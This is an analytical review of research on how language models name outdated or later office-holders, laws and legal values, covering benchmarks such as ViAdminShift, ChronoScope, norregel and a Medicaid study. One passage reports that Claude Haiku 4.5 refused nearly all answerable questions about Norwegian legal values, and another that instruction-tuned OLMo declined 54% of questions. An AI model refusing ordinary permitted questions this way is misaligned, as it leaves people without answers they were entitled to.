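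The resource contains 7,995 questions. Almost every question whose answer changed with the reform includes both the old and new answers, so a program can separate outdated answers from other mistakes. Phan and Nguyen also included places that the reform left alone. They sorted wards into four groups by whether the province had changed and whether the ward itself had changed. A model that knows little about Vietnamese geography should do badly on all four groups, while one whose knowledge is only out of date should do well on the unchanged places.

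Seven small models that had not learned about the reform showed the second pattern. They answered 73–91% of questions correctly when neither the ward nor the province had changed. When both had changed, they answered at most 1% correctly, and 88–95% of their answers would have been correct before the reform. Part of this gap arises because a question about an unchanged place contains the place's name, and repeating that name is often enough to answer correctly.

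In their main experiment, Phan and Nguyen asked models short questions about old addresses. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reform. Of 67 models, 20 passed. But when the same question didn't mention the reform, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases, and between 14% and 100% of their answers named only the old one. Adding a date to the question was enough to make most of the 20 give the new province again.

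Most of these models were current. Without a reminder, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the new province for 52% of the wards, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 51%, Grok-4.7 for 41% and GPT-6-Luna for 24%. Claude Fable 5.1 did so for 2%, which understates how well it did. In 70% of its answers, it named the old province first and then added that the province had changed, which would not mislead an attentive reader.

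The wording of the questions may explain some of the old answers. Someone who gives an address in a district that no longer exists might want to know which province the address used to be in. To test this, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their post-reform names and left out the district. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85–93% of cases. Other models still often gave the old one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, so for that model at least, the wording is not the main cause.

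The results also show that a model can miss a change that came well before its cutoff. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from August 2026, failed the test for knowledge of the reform. Its developer does not state a cutoff, but *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* estimates early 2026, about half a year after the reform. If this is right, the model's old answers were avoidable in the sense that the information was available, though the model apparently never learned it. The avoidable errors therefore include cases where a model failed to learn of a change and cases where it learned of the change but did not use it.

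ViAdminShift covers one reform in one language, and the web has far more text about a new president than about a ward's new province. ViAdminShift's rates are therefore not reliable estimates of how often the same models name a former president.

### What stating the date changes

Developers can tell a model the date in the system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's question, but the error often remains. Phan and Nguyen tried this on 12 models that had learned about the reform, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Ten still named only the old province in 68–100% of their answers.

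van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, offer a possible reason. They measured a model's current year in two ways. One was to ask for it. The other was to have the model continue a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and check the tense of the next word. A model with a sense of the present should prefer "was" for past years and "is" or "will" for later ones. The first year in which the past tense becomes less likely than the alternatives is the model's current year by this measure.

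Across 13 base models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, the tense-based year was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. It can therefore help estimate a cutoff that a developer has not published. The stated year was unreliable in the base models that the researchers tested, and became stable only during post-training.

They then tried to change both years with a system prompt that read "The current year is", followed by one of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They had trained a version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, to expect such a prompt. When asked for the year, it repeated the one in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but the tense-based year matched in only 1.7% of cases and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the year it had been given, but its use of tense matched that year in only 53.3%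 of cases.

A model can therefore report the right date yet not write as if that date were the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether a stated year changes which holder a model names, so it is unclear whether this gap between reporting a date and using it explains the Vietnamese results. The tense a model uses and the office-holder it names may depend on different parts of the model.

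In an appendix, they did ask about holders, without stating a date. For each of 18 subjects, including the Summer Olympics, the Nobel Prizes and the British prime minister, they wrote three wordings of a prompt about the most recent case. They tested two sizes of OLMo2, whose training text ends in December 2023, and judged the answers by what was current in 2023. The base models gave a current answer to 4% of the prompts and a real but older one to 81%. Their answers to the other 15% named no valid holder.

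Almost all of these outdated answers were avoidable. The marking was generous, since an answer passed if it had been correct on any day of 2023, so the 2022 Nobel laureates would have counted as current. The rate may be high largely because these were base models, which only continue text, and much of the training text containing the words "most recent" was already old. After instruction training, the same models declined to answer 54% of the questions, and their remaining answers were closer to the cutoff.

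### Outdated office-holders in public chatbots

Chatbots with web access should be able to avoid both kinds of error, but in the 2025 incidents they did not always do so. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU and BBC study, reports that when ChatGPT named Francis as pope, the source it cited had the correct information. The old name therefore probably came from the model's training. The conclave had ended only weeks earlier, almost certainly after the model's cutoff, so the result could not have been in its training data.

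In another case from the toolkit, the source was out of date. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join, and accurately cited a CBC article from 2023. Sweden joined in 2024. DW found a similar error in an answer that named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general after Mark Rutte had succeeded him.

It is harder to establish how common such answers were. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), reported that outdated information was among the most common problems in the study. Journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, but this figure includes every kind of inaccuracy, from invented facts to altered quotations.

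Nearly six months after Leo's election, ChatGPT was still giving some users outdated answers about the pope. The National Catholic Register reports that on 31 October 2025 it replied to one query that "there has never been a Pope Leo XIV". When another user tried to correct it for calling Francis the current pope, it answered that "Pope Leo XIV does not exist" and that Francis was still pope as of October 2025.

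## Later holders named for an earlier date

A model asked about the present can only name an earlier holder by mistake, but one asked about the past can also make a successor error and name a later one. T5, for example, gave Theresa May as the head of the British government for 2011. Sometimes the model names today's holder, which Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026) call drift towards the present in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*. To measure it, they built ChronoScope, a collection of 1,469,628 short conversations about dated facts.

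### Conversations that state the year once

People seldom repeat the year in every question. Someone who asks who was British prime minister in 2012 may then ask who the deputy was, expecting an answer for 2012. ChronoScope's conversations, called chains, imitate this. The first question always states a year. In "carryover" chains, the largest of the eleven types, one follow-up leaves the year out. In "scope switch" chains, the follow-up gives a new year. Most chains have two questions, and the longest have eleven.

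A program generated the questions from fixed templates and copies of Wikidata from 2022 to 2025. For each date, it kept one answer per subject and relation, and where possible it also stored the answer for 2025. Every model was told to reply with only the answer and to keep an established time period "unless it is explicitly changed", so the instructions covered follow-up questions that gave no date.

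One published chain is about Jaakko Astola, a Finnish academic:

1. The first question is "Which organization did Jaakko Astola work for in 2022?" The reference answer is the Research Council of Finland. Atri and colleagues do not score this answer, because the question gives the year.
2. The follow-up is "Which organization was it a member of?" The template's "it" stands for Astola, and the year is still 2022. The reference answer is Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars.
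3. Wikidata has a different answer to the follow-up for 2025. A model that gives the 2025 answer has drifted. Any other wrong name is an ordinary error.

The researchers ran the chains in three settings. With correct history, the model is given the first question and its reference answer before the follow-up. With its own history, it is given its own answer instead, right or wrong. With no history, it is given only "Which organization was it a member of?", which nobody could answer because the question does not mention Astola, so low scores are expected in this setting.

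The example is flawed even when the model is given the correct history. After the words "Research Council of Finland", "it" seems to refer to the council, so a model could answer wrongly without confusing any dates. Scholars also often belong to several academies at once, and ChronoScope keeps only one, so a model might name an academy that Astola belonged to in 2022 and still be counted as having drifted.

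Some reference answers are wrong. In another published chain, the question is which party the German politician Carlo Graaff belonged to in 2022, and the reference answer is "Nazi Party", which ceased to exist in 1945. ChronoScope treats a fact with no recorded end date as still true, so a missing end date in Wikidata can make a membership appear to last decades longer than it did.

Drift also covers only some successor errors. If a model were asked for the British prime minister in 2011, "Keir Starmer" would count as drift because he held the office in 2025, but "Theresa May" would count only as wrong. GPT-3.5's training text ended in 2021, when Boris Johnson was prime minister. If it answered "Boris Johnson" for 2011, it would be giving the most recent prime minister in that text, but the scoring would not count this as drift.

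### How often the models drifted

The table gives results for six of the nine models. Accuracy covers all scored follow-ups, while drift covers only those whose present-day answer differs from the right one.

| Model | Correct history: accuracy | Correct history: drift | Own history: accuracy | Own history: drift | No history: accuracy | No history: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.1% | 16.3% | 29.4% | 21.5% | 19.2% | 29.2% |
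| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 19.7% | 22.5% | 25.4% | 14.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 22.6% | 18.8% | 28.4% | 11.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 18.8% | 0.7% | 12.5% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.7% | 8.4% | 18.4% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7% | 8.1% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini drifted more when they had to rely on their own earlier answers, and even more with no history, as one would expect if a model defaults to the present when it has less to indicate the year. But the six open-weight models drifted less when they worked from their own answers, with rates falling to between 0.2% and 1.3%.

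The paper's text obscures this difference. It gives a drift rate of roughly 2% to 8% "across all models" with correct history, but that range fits only the open-weight models. The three proprietary models in the same table drifted on 16.3% to 22.6% of eligible questions. The text also calls drift "substantial" when models are given their own answers, which is true of the proprietary models but hardly of a model that drifts on 1% of questions.

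Atri and colleagues suggest that larger models drift more because they have memorised present-day facts more firmly. DeepSeek-V3 fits this explanation poorly, since it has 671 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as Mistral-7B, but drifted about as often. A more mundane explanation is that a model can only drift to a present-day answer it knows, so models with more knowledge have more chances to make this error.

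All nine models are old by now. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. The rates are not estimates for the chatbots of December 2026.

### Is drift the main error?

Atri and colleagues call drift the dominant type of error. Whether this is right depends partly on which of the paper's two definitions of drift the percentages use. The formula divides the number of present-day answers by the number of questions where such an answer would be wrong. In the discussion of the results, drift is a share of the model's wrong answers.

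Suppose a model answers 100 of these questions. It gets 40 right, gives the present-day holder for 15 and makes some other mistake on 45. Drift is 15% by the formula but 25% as a share of errors, because 15 of the 60 wrong answers give the present-day holder.

Drift accounts for less than half of GPT-4's errors on either reading. If the 16.3% is a share of wrong answers, it is already well below half. Under the formula, present-day answers could exceed half of the errors only if GPT-4 got more than 67% of the eligible questions right, and its accuracy across all follow-ups was 44.1%. If it was equally accurate on the eligible questions, about 29% of its errors there were present-day answers.

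Drift might still be the largest single type of error if the other errors are split among many types. Showing this would require counts of predecessors, successors who have since left, and names not on the timeline, but the paper gives none of these counts.

With correct history, Qwen-2.5-7B drifted more often when the follow-up stated a year than when it omitted one, the opposite of what we would expect if the missing year caused the drift. It drifted on 7.8% of eligible questions in carryover chains, where the follow-up has no year. In scope-switch chains, where the follow-up states a new year, it drifted on 18.7% and answered only 2.7% correctly. The model may have copied the answer it had just seen for the first year, which would count as drift if that holder was still in place in 2025.

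There is also no good evidence that drift builds up as a conversation goes on. In one table, drift rises from 6.4% at the first follow-up to 9.7% from the fifth onwards, while accuracy falls from 16.4% to 10.4%. But every model in the main results had an overall accuracy of at least 23.4% with correct history, which could not be the average of figures this low. The two sets of figures must come from different chains or different scoring. Two other tables give different accuracies for Qwen-2.5-7B's final answers in two-question chains, 48% and 19%.

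The overall scores do not represent ChronoScope as a whole either, because chains with more than two questions had much more weight in the tests than they have in the collection. At least 85% of the collection's chains have two questions and only one scored answer, so the final answer and the whole chain are right or wrong together. Qwen-2.5-7B got the final answer right in 38.7% of chains but every answer right in just 8.9%. This gap is possible only if about 30% or more of the tested chains had more than two questions.

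The templates' wording does not seem to cause the drift. When Atri and colleagues had GPT-5 rephrase the questions in 10,000 chains, GPT-4's drift with correct history barely changed, from 16.8% to 17.0%, though drift rose for some smaller models.

ChronoScope provides good evidence that models sometimes give today's answer to a question about the past, even when told to keep to the earlier year, but the rates it reports are much less reliable.

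### New laws applied to old cases

A study of Chinese court cases compares the two directions of error more cleanly. China's Civil Code replaced a group of older statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law, on 1 January 2021. New law generally does not apply to earlier events, so a court deciding a case in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may have to use a repealed statute. In the terms used for office-holders, the law in force is the holder, the date of the decisive events is the question time, and the Code is the successor.

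Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the old statutes and half the Code. They gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. They scored the answers against the provisions the court had cited. Models got credit only for naming a relevant provision in the right version, and lost marks for naming irrelevant ones.

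Nine models each answered four random samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases. All nine scored above 70% when the Code applied and below 25% when the older law did. Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest gap, scoring 82.0% on new-law cases and 1.4% on old-law ones. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% and 23.7%.

Huang and colleagues sorted the errors into three kinds. In an old-to-new error, the model cited the Code when the case required an older statute. A new-to-old error is the reverse. In an irrelevant-law error, the model cited no version of the required law. If a case required three laws, each missed law counted as a third of an error, so that complicated cases did not dominate the totals.

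Old-to-new errors made up between 69% and 94% of the total, depending on the model, and new-to-old errors at most 14%. The samples contained equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, so the imbalance does not come from more chances to err in one direction. However, the scoring was strict, because it counted citing both the old and new versions of a law as an error towards the wrong version.

The models had some knowledge of the old statutes. When shown the text of a provision, they could tell whether it came from the Code or an older law at least 88% of the time, and they scored above 80% on a short test of the rules for choosing between the two. Reminding the models in the instructions to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 13.1% to 50.3% at medium reasoning effort. With the same reminder, Claude Opus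 4.6 improved only to 11.3% at its highest effort, and one small Qwen model got slightly worse.

More recent models still favour the Code, though less strongly. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.3% on old-law cases and 71.7% on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on old-law cases peaked at 41.0% at medium effort and fell to 32.9% at maximum effort, so longer reasoning does not reliably fix the problem.

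The legal task is harder than naming an office-holder for a given year. The facts may span several years, and the model has to decide which event matters. Exceptions also allow the Code to govern some earlier events, for instance where the old law had a gap. The study's rates therefore do not apply to questions about presidents or coaches, but the study does show a strong tendency to choose the later answer when both are available.

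### Facts from after a stated date

Other researchers have given models a past date and asked them to behave as if they knew nothing later. A model can fail this test without making a successor error, by giving a true answer that it should have withheld. The tests still show how easily later knowledge enters an answer about an earlier time.

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used four tasks: predicting share prices, dating unexpected events, listing facts about a topic and listing research papers. For the share prices and unexpected events, they first checked that the model knew the outcome. They then asked again, telling the model to assume that the present date was before the event. If the model still gave the outcome, it had leaked later information.

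For unexpected events, such as disasters and election results, the leak was largest when the supposed date was close to the event. GPT-4o gave the true date in 67.3% of cases when the supposed date was a week before the event, 34.0% when it was a month before and 12.1% when it was a year before. An explicit instruction not to use later information reduced these figures to 38.0%, 9.5% and 3.5%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which leaked in more than 70% of cases at every interval.

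These questions are awkwardly designed because asking for the exact date of a disaster reveals that it happened, so the model can only decline to answer or leak knowledge from after its assigned date. The paper's example is also faulty. It asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground but sets the present at 28 January 2012, fifteen days after the accident.

In the task closest to testing for successor errors, Liu and colleagues asked models for facts about a topic, such as Apple, using only what was known by a certain date. They counted a fact as leaked if it was missing from the Wikipedia article of the time but present in a later version. Leakage rates ranged from 10% to 23%. Some of the facts counted as leaks may already have been known by the date, because editors also add old facts to articles.

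*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect of distance with 900 historical events from the thirteenth century onwards. The researchers told Llama 3.3 to assume its knowledge ended in a certain year and asked whether a later event had occurred. It correctly answered no in 67.3% of cases when the cutoff was the year of the event and in 74.9% when the cutoff was nine years earlier. When the model first had to restate its cutoff and recall a relevant dated fact, the success rate was around 90% at every distance.

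Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate, from 50.5% to 25.1%, on questions about the consequences of events after the cutoff. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning brings more later facts into the answer. The written reasoning also doesn't reliably show whether a model used later facts. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that models told to ignore later events kept an advantage in forecasting them, even when their written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction.

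In role play, the character sets the past date. *TimeChara* (2024) gives the example of a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school and mentioning his future wife. In *Concept Incongruence* (2025), Bai, Peng and colleagues had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about American presidents. Llama 3.1 declined to answer or said it did not know on 18.7% of the questions about presidents after the character's death, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 9.6%. GPT-4.1 nano and Gemma 2 hardly ever did. One model playing Marie Curie, who died in 1934, said it did not know the 46th president, then claimed to have asked Curie's husband and named Joe Biden.

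"Joe Biden" is the right answer to that question, so it is not temporally shifted. The error is that Curie could not have known it, though some users might prefer a character who can talk about the present. Llama was also less accurate in character, naming the right president 92% of the time, compared with every time when it answered as itself. Bai and colleagues do not report whether the wrong presidents were earlier or later than the right one.

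### Which questions draw earlier or later holders

A question about the first holder on a timeline allows only successor errors, just as a question about the present allows only predecessor errors. For holders in between, a model can make either error. Wallat and colleagues counted the previous and next holders together, so their figures for temporal shift do not show which was more common.

When a model could make either error, which one it makes seems to depend partly on how long before the end of its training the change happened. The Chinese Civil Code had been in force for years by the time training ended, and models applied it to cases it did not govern. Vietnam's new provinces dated only from July 2025, and models that had learned of them still tended to give the old ones. The questions also differed, since the Chinese cases were about past events and the Vietnamese addresses had no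 date.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains 312 legal questions written around amendments to German statutes. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. Email objections had become valid that January, so a model that relies on the old rule will wrongly demand a signed letter. In another, a police officer orders a blood test from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. The exception that allows this for traffic offences did not begin until that August, so a model that relies on the current rule will wrongly approve the test.

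Models without a search tool did very badly on amendments made after their training cutoff. On the older cases, web search tended to shift models' answers towards the newer law. Prior and colleagues tested different models on the two groups of questions, so the scores cannot show which error is more common overall.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) proposes that predecessor errors come from an excess of text about the older fact, the same cause Wallat and colleagues suggested for temporal inertia, but tests this only indirectly. This explanation would fit the Vietnamese results, but it fits the Chinese ones less well, since the Contract Law had been in force for two decades before the Code replaced it, long enough for a great deal to be written about it.

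Present evidence suggests that models are most likely to name a predecessor when asked for the current holder, particularly soon after a change, and most likely to name a successor when asked about a time before a long-established change. Naming a successor seems especially likely if the model has to work out the date from the facts of a case, as in the Chinese judgments.

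## Matching answers to the record, and ruling out chance

To count predecessor and successor errors, researchers compare each wrong answer with a timeline. This is easy for American presidents but harder for a post that changes hands often. NK Lokomotiva, a football club in Zagreb, had 18 coaches between 2010 and 2026, several of them for only a few weeks. Part of its timeline looks like this:

| Coach | From | To |
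|---|---|---|
| Ante Čačić | October 2011 | December 2011 |
| Tomislav Ivković | December 2011 | May 2015 |
| Marko Pinčić (caretaker) | May 2015 | June 2015 |
| Ante Čačić | June 2015 | September 2015 |
| Sreten Ćuk | September 2015 | May 2016 |
| Valentin Barišić | May 2016 | July 2016 |
| Mario Tokić (caretaker) | July 2016 | July 2016 |
| Tomislav Ivković | July 2016 | November 2016 |
| Mario Tokić | November 2016 | December 2017 |
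| Draženko Prskalo (caretaker) | December 2017 | December 2017 |
| Goran Tomić | December 2017 | January 2021 |

### Labelling an answer

Suppose the question is who coached Lokomotiva in 2018. The right answer is Goran Tomić, who was in charge all year. Six possible answers would get these labels:

| Answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G. Tomic | Correct | The same man, without the accent |
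| Mario Tokić | Predecessor error | Left in December 2017 |
| Silvijo Čabraja | Successor error | Took over in June 2021 |
| Ferenčina | Temporally shifted, direction unknown | Roy Ferenčina coached the club until 2010, Damir Ferenčina in 2025 |
| Slaven Bilić | Unmatched | Never coached the club |
| I don't know | Abstention | Names nobody |

The program that Elbadry and colleagues used to sort answers into their five categories first converts each answer to lower case, replaces punctuation with spaces and puts accented letters into a standard form. It then looks for a holder in five ways, in this order, and stops at the first match: the whole name, the distinctive words left after removing titles and articles, the surname, a single word anywhere in the answer, and a place name. Some spelling variants still need a list of aliases. For example, the standard form separates the accent from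 "ć" but leaves "æ" unchanged, so "Solskjær" and "Solskjaer" remain different words.

Matching on surnames catches more answers but makes some ambiguous, such as "Ferenčina", the surname of two men who coached the club. Elbadry and colleagues' program treats an ambiguous match as no match, which would class this answer as a confabulation or the equivalent. That seems wrong here, since neither man coached the club in 2018 and the answer is therefore temporally shifted whichever one the model meant.

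The timeline has to extend beyond the date in the question, or answers that name a successor will seem to match no one. It also has to include either all caretakers or none. Prskalo was caretaker for three weeks between Tokić and Tomić, so Tokić is two places before Tomić if caretakers count and one place before him if they don't. Either rule is defensible if the researcher chooses it before counting. Recording the distance in years as well makes the results depend less on this choice, because Tokić left less than a month before 2018 began whether or not caretakers count.

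Returning holders cause the same difficulty here as Trump does in the list of presidents. Elbadry and colleagues match a returning holder to the most recently ended spell that began by the model's cutoff. If a recent model named Čačić for 2013, between his two spells, this rule would select his 2015 spell and count him as a successor. Such answers should be counted separately from predecessors and successors.

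Transition years are easier to handle because researchers can leave them out, as Elbadry and colleagues do. At Lokomotiva, this leaves 10 of the 17 years from 2010 to 2026, counting 2026 so far. Only four of the 18 coaches are ever the right answer, so the other 14 can appear only as mistakes. Leaving out transition years makes marking more reliable, but it favours people who stayed in a post for a long time, who have probably also had more written about them.

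Abstentions also need their own category, but they are hard to classify when the answer declines and still names someone. Elbadry and colleagues' program labels an answer a refusal only if it finds no holder's name in it, so "I cannot confirm whether Mario Tokić was still the coach" would count as naming Tokić.

### How many neighbours chance would produce

Even a correct match may be a coincidence. Suppose a researcher has 200 wrong answers about offices with 12 holders each. In 90 of them, the model named a real holder from the wrong time, and in 60 of those 90, that person held the office immediately before or after the right holder.

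If the model had picked at random from the 11 other holders, it would have named a neighbour about 16 times in 90 answers (2 in 11). If the right answer were always the first or last holder on a timeline, who has only one neighbour, the expected number would be about 8. The model named a neighbour 60 times, far more than either, so its wrong names are closer to the right one than random choices would be.

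But no model picks holders at random. It names famous ones more often, and if famous holders happen to be next to each other on the timeline, many of its errors will be neighbours whatever year the question states. A better baseline gives each holder a weight *w*, the share of the model's answers about that office that name this person. For any one question, the expected share of neighbours among the matched errors is then:

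(*w* of the previous holder + *w* of the next holder) / (1 − *w* of the right holder)

With 12 equally likely holders, this gives 2/11 again. If the model instead names the right holder in 20% of its answers about the office, the previous one in 30% and the next one in 18%, the expected share is 0.48/0.80, or 60%, which is 54 of the 90 answers. If the weights were similar for the other questions, the 60 neighbours would be hardly more than expected. The weights should preferably come from separate questions with no date, such as "Name someone who has held this office", because otherwise the baseline would depend partly on the errors being tested.

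Both baselines take the 90 matches as given. The number of matches to expect by chance depends on which names the model is choosing between. If it guesses at random from 40 well-known politicians, 11 of whom are other holders of the office, chance would produce about 55 matches in 200 wrong answers. With thousands of names to choose from, chance would produce almost none.

### Shuffling the years

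A shuffle test does not require estimating weights. The researcher keeps the model's answers as they are, randomly reassigns the question years within each office, and scores the answers again. Repeating this many times shows how many of the answers would name neighbours if they were unrelated to the year.

Here is a small invented case with five holders and one question about each.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
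|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct holder | A | B | C | D | E |
| Unchanging model | C | C | C | C | C |
| Late model | A | A | B | C | D |

The unchanging model names a neighbour twice, in years 2 and 4. Shuffling the years doesn't change that count, because the model always answers C and C has two neighbours. The late model names a neighbour four times. After shuffling, its average falls to 1.6, and only 6 of the 120 possible orders give as many as four.

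The unchanging model's two errors are still temporally shifted, since B and D are next to C. The test shows only that the year in the question did not influence those errors. The year did influence the late model's answers, although the model applied it badly.

Years must be shuffled only among questions about the same office. If a year moved from a question about the Bank of England to one about a football club, the names would no longer match anything, and every model would appear to use the date. A model that is nearly always right makes few neighbour errors, but shuffling turns many of its right answers into wrong ones, so the fair comparison is the share of neighbours among matched wrong answers before and after shuffling.

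In their experiment with random years, Wallat and colleagues put the new years into the questions and asked the models again. Shuffling, by contrast, needs no new answers, so researchers could apply it to results they already have.

### Dated values in Norwegian law

A benchmark with numeric answers shows how much the baseline matters in practice. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for values in Norwegian law, such as tax rates, benefit amounts and age limits, at stated dates. A program extracted the questions and the history of each value from official legal texts. The main analysis uses 880 questions.

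An answer counts as outdated if it equals an earlier value from the same history. Any other wrong number counts as wrong, including a value that came into force later. In the first run, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct value for 46.7% of questions, an outdated one for 6.5% and a wrong one for 46.4%. Dividing the wrong answers further gives these counts:

| Type of answer | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
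|---|---|---|
| Correct | 411 | 354 |
| Earlier value | 57 | 57 |
| Later value | 49 | 41 |
| Value not in the history | 359 | 319 |
| Refusal or unreadable answer | 4 | 109 |

The outdated figure of 6.5% covers only predecessors. With later values included, Opus 5.5 gave 106 temporally shifted answers, about 12% of the total, and successors were almost as common as predecessors. More than three times as many answers matched nothing in the history.

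Some of these 359 values are genuine old values that count as missing because Nicolaysen split a history wherever the program could not follow it reliably, and they date from before the split. An outdated answer can also pass as correct on 234 of the 880 questions, where an earlier value equals the correct one, for instance because a rate went up and came back down.

Refusals also affected the comparison between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable number in 94% of its answers, and all 30 that Nicolaysen's AI assistant read from a random sample were refusals. Its 0.1% rate of outdated answers is therefore very weak evidence of how often it would confuse periods if it answered. Counting only usable answers raises Sonnet 4.6's share of correct answers from 40.2% to 45.9%.

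In a second run, Nicolaysen tested whether models give outdated values more often when the right value came into force after their training cutoff. Five models gave 115 usable answers about such values and 1,877 about older ones. The share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for values newer than the cutoff, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 28.9. This supported the hypothesis under the rule Nicolaysen had published in advance.

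However, questions about values from after the cutoff also had more earlier values, averaging 7.7 to 9.6 depending on the model, compared with about 6.2 for the other questions. A guessed number was therefore more likely to match an old value by chance. Nicolaysen had planned a check for this, which counts an answer as outdated only if it equals the most recent value that differs from the right one. With one target per question in both groups, the effect fell to 3.9 points (interval −3.6 to 12.7). Every other planned check supported the hypothesis, but only this one equalized the number of targets, and Nicolaysen concludes that the support is not robust.

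Part of the fall was unavoidable, because the stricter count also excludes answers that really were outdated but gave an older value. Across all models, about 56% of outdated answers gave the most recent different value. If that share were the same before and after the cutoff, the effect would have fallen to about 10 points. The observed effect of 3.9 points is lower, which suggests that chance matches had inflated the original figure, but the interval also includes 10. It remains unclear from these data whether the cutoff matters here.

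Names differ from numbers, so norregel's rates do not carry over to office-holders. A guessed percentage can easily equal an old rate by accident, while a guessed name seldom belongs to a former holder unless the model is choosing from a small group. A model can also extrapolate a number, but not a name. If it knows that a benefit rises every year, it may work out a plausible amount that never applied. This may be one reason why so many of the Norwegian answers matched nothing in the record. Opus 5.5 gave the right percentage 70.8% of the time but the right amount in kroner only 32.9% of the time.

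The number of targets still affects the chance of a match when the answers are names. A guess has more chances to match a coach from a club that has had 18 than from one that has had four. Comparisons between offices, or between periods before and after a cutoff, can therefore mislead in the same way.

### The right answer for somewhere else

A wrong answer can also be the correct answer for a different place at the stated time. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, looked for such substitutions in questions about Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each state sets its own income limits, as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits as of July 2025, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each model answered all 153 questions twice.

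Many of the limits that the models seemed to have taken from another state had also applied in the state the question was about. For example, Claude gave 41% as the standard for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Feng therefore checked each state's own records before looking at other states. The next table counts only answers that were identical both times.

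| Answers counted as another state's value | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong answer that equals another state's current value | 37 | 47 |
| Leaving out values from a partial history of the state itself | 16 | 32 |
| Leaving out all its values from 2018 to 2024 | 10 | 25 |
| Leaving out every number in its own rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

The history rows also allow for a five-point difference between two ways of reporting the same limit. Feng's main result uses the full history from 2018. The counts of 10 and 25 are about one quarter and one half of the original counts, respectively.

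Claude consistently gave an earlier value from the right state for 22 questions and another state's value for 10, while GPT did so for 16 and 25. These counts depend partly on the order of the checks, because it is impossible to tell from the number alone which fact the model drew on. Oklahoma's 41% counts as outdated because Feng checked Oklahoma first. If Feng had checked Iowa first, the same answer would have counted as a substitution between states.

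Asking each question twice was meant to remove guesses, but this works better for Claude than for GPT. Feng ran GPT at temperature zero, where a model picks the most likely word at every step, so GPT tends to repeat even a poor guess. If only one of the two answers has to match, Claude gave another state's value for 27 questions and GPT for 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only 11 of Claude's 51 consistent errors and 15 of GPT's 62 matched nothing in Feng's records, a much smaller share than in the Norwegian study. Feng compared each answer with the state's history, national figures and 50 other jurisdictions, and the three limits take only 30 to 36 different values each, so almost any plausible percentage matches something in the records. The smaller share therefore does not mean that the models invented less.

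The same ambiguity can arise with names. Mark Carney was governor of the Bank of Canada until 2013 and then of the Bank of England until 2020. Suppose a model names Carney as governor of the Bank of Canada in 2015, when the right answer was Stephen Poloz. This is a predecessor error, because Carney held the post before Poloz. But Carney was governor of the Bank of England in 2015, so the error could also come from confusing the two banks. A researcher with only the Canadian timeline would record a confusion of dates and miss that possibility.

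Varying only the year in the question can help separate the explanations. If the model names Carney as governor of the Bank of Canada for every year after 2013, including 2022, when he no longer ran the Bank of England, an outdated association with Canada is more likely. If it stops naming him for years after 2020, confusion between the two banks is more plausible.

### A name that matches nothing

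Unmatched answers are not necessarily random either. Elbadry and colleagues illustrate confabulation with Llama-2-7B's answer that Slaven Bilić coaches NK Lokomotiva. Nikica Jelavić became the club's coach in June 2025. Bilić has never coached the club, and its list of coaches has no significant gap since 2007, so the answer is correctly labelled unmatched.

But Bilić did coach Lokomotiv Moscow, in the 2012–13 season. Without the cities, the two clubs' names differ by one letter. The model may have connected "Lokomotiva" with Bilić because his name often appeared near "Lokomotiv" in its training text. The answer would then come from the wrong club and also be more than a decade old. It would not be temporally shifted in the sense used so far, because Bilić coached a different club, but calling it invented would also be misleading.

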